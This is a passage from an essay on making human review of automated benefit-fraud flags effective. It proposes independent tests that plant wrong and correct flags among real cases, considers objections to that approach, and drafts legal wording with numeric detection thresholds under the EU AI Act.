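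Mondaq's commentary lists eight elements to check: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. Timing is easy to overlook. An employee who approves a goal for an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, may not have approved the data it consults or the messages it sends along the way.

An audit of this kind still can't show whether the caseworker reads the payslips correctly. Planted errors can, so a regulator needs both methods.

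European regulators may be able to ask for such a test under existing law. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be effective and says its aim is to prevent or minimise risks. They read this as setting a minimum standard for oversight measures. On that reading, a provider would struggle to claim compliance if its design left reviewers unable to catch most planted errors, even if its manual was complete.

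### Objections to planting errors

Testing adds to the cost of review. If the agency added 20 wrong and 20 correct test flags to each batch of 590, and each took half an hour to review, the caseworker would need 20 hours on top of the usual 295, or about 7% more. Someone would also have to prepare the test cases. The extra work seems reasonable to find out whether the caseworker's usual review achieves anything. It is less reasonable for a small firm that makes 50 automated decisions a year, because a useful test might need more than 50 cases. An outside expert could instead re-examine all 50 decisions.

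Staff may see the tests as surveillance. Managers could use the scores to punish people for missing errors they had no time to find, and the blame would again fall on the person with the least control. It would help to tell staff that tests take place, and to show each caseworker her own results but managers only the combined figure. Twenty cases are also too few to rank people reliably. A caseworker who catches 12 of 20 errors has a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%, which overlaps widely with that of a colleague who catches 8.

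Reviewers might also fake disagreement. If managers demand more overrides, a caseworker can clear every tenth flag without reading it. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override outputs to feel needed. Such overrides would raise the override rate but not improve the test result. Someone who clears one flag in ten at random catches 10% of the wrong flags and also overturns 10% of the correct ones, so the gap between the two rates is zero.

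The hardest objection is that the planted cases may not be realistic. An agency that prepares its own test has a reason to make the errors obvious, so an outside tester should choose them. Reusing old cases also limits the test to the kinds of error that somebody has already discovered. If the cases come from successful appeals, they leave out people who never complained. The agency should therefore also have someone independently re-examine a random sample of its real decisions, which can turn up errors nobody thought to plant.

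For biased outputs, the tester could instead plant pairs of files that are identical except for the claimant's name or nationality and see whether the caseworker treats them differently.

Planting errors can also change how carefully people look. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. If a company with a very reliable system plants many errors for a single week, its reviewers may do much better that week than during the rest of the year. Planting a few errors all year round avoids this and may help keep reviewers alert.

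### Rewriting a vague duty

According to the commentary on Mondaq, AI policies and contracts often contain some version of the sentence "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review." The benefits agency would comply if its caseworker clicked "confirm" 590 times. A legislature could instead write:

1. Before the agency stops a payment because of a flag, a caseworker must decide whether the claimant is entitled to it. Her task is to catch flags on honest claims.
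2. The agency must show her the data behind the flag and give her enough time to obtain payslips, with an average of at least 30 minutes per flag. She may clear a flag without anyone's approval. The agency must not set targets for confirming flags or require more paperwork for clearing them.
3. Each year, an independent tester must place at least 200 wrong and 200 correct flags among the real ones. The results must show, with 95% confidence, that caseworkers catch at least 60% of the wrong flags and clear no more than 20% of the correct ones. The agency must publish the results.
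4. If the agency fails the test, it must not stop payments because of flags until it passes a new one. It must also re-examine every payment it has stopped since it last passed, and repay anyone who lost money wrongly.

The agency could still use the flags to decide whom to phone while it improves its review.

The figures are invented, and 60% may well be too low. If caseworkers caught exactly that share, 198 of the 495 honest claimants would still lose their payments. But a legislator who thinks this is unacceptable can propose a higher figure. If the law required only "review", she would have no figure to raise.

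The phrase "with 95% confidence" also determines who bears the uncertainty. The law as written requires caseworkers to catch at least 134 of 200 planted errors, so that the whole interval lies above 60%. A more lenient law could fail the agency only if the whole interval lay below 60%, which would mean 106 or fewer catches. With a result between 107 and 133, the agency would have to stop under the stricter law but could carry on under the lenient one. The stricter law puts the burden of proof on the agency, as Green would, and the agency, unlike a claimant whose payment has stopped, can shorten the period of doubt by paying for a larger test.
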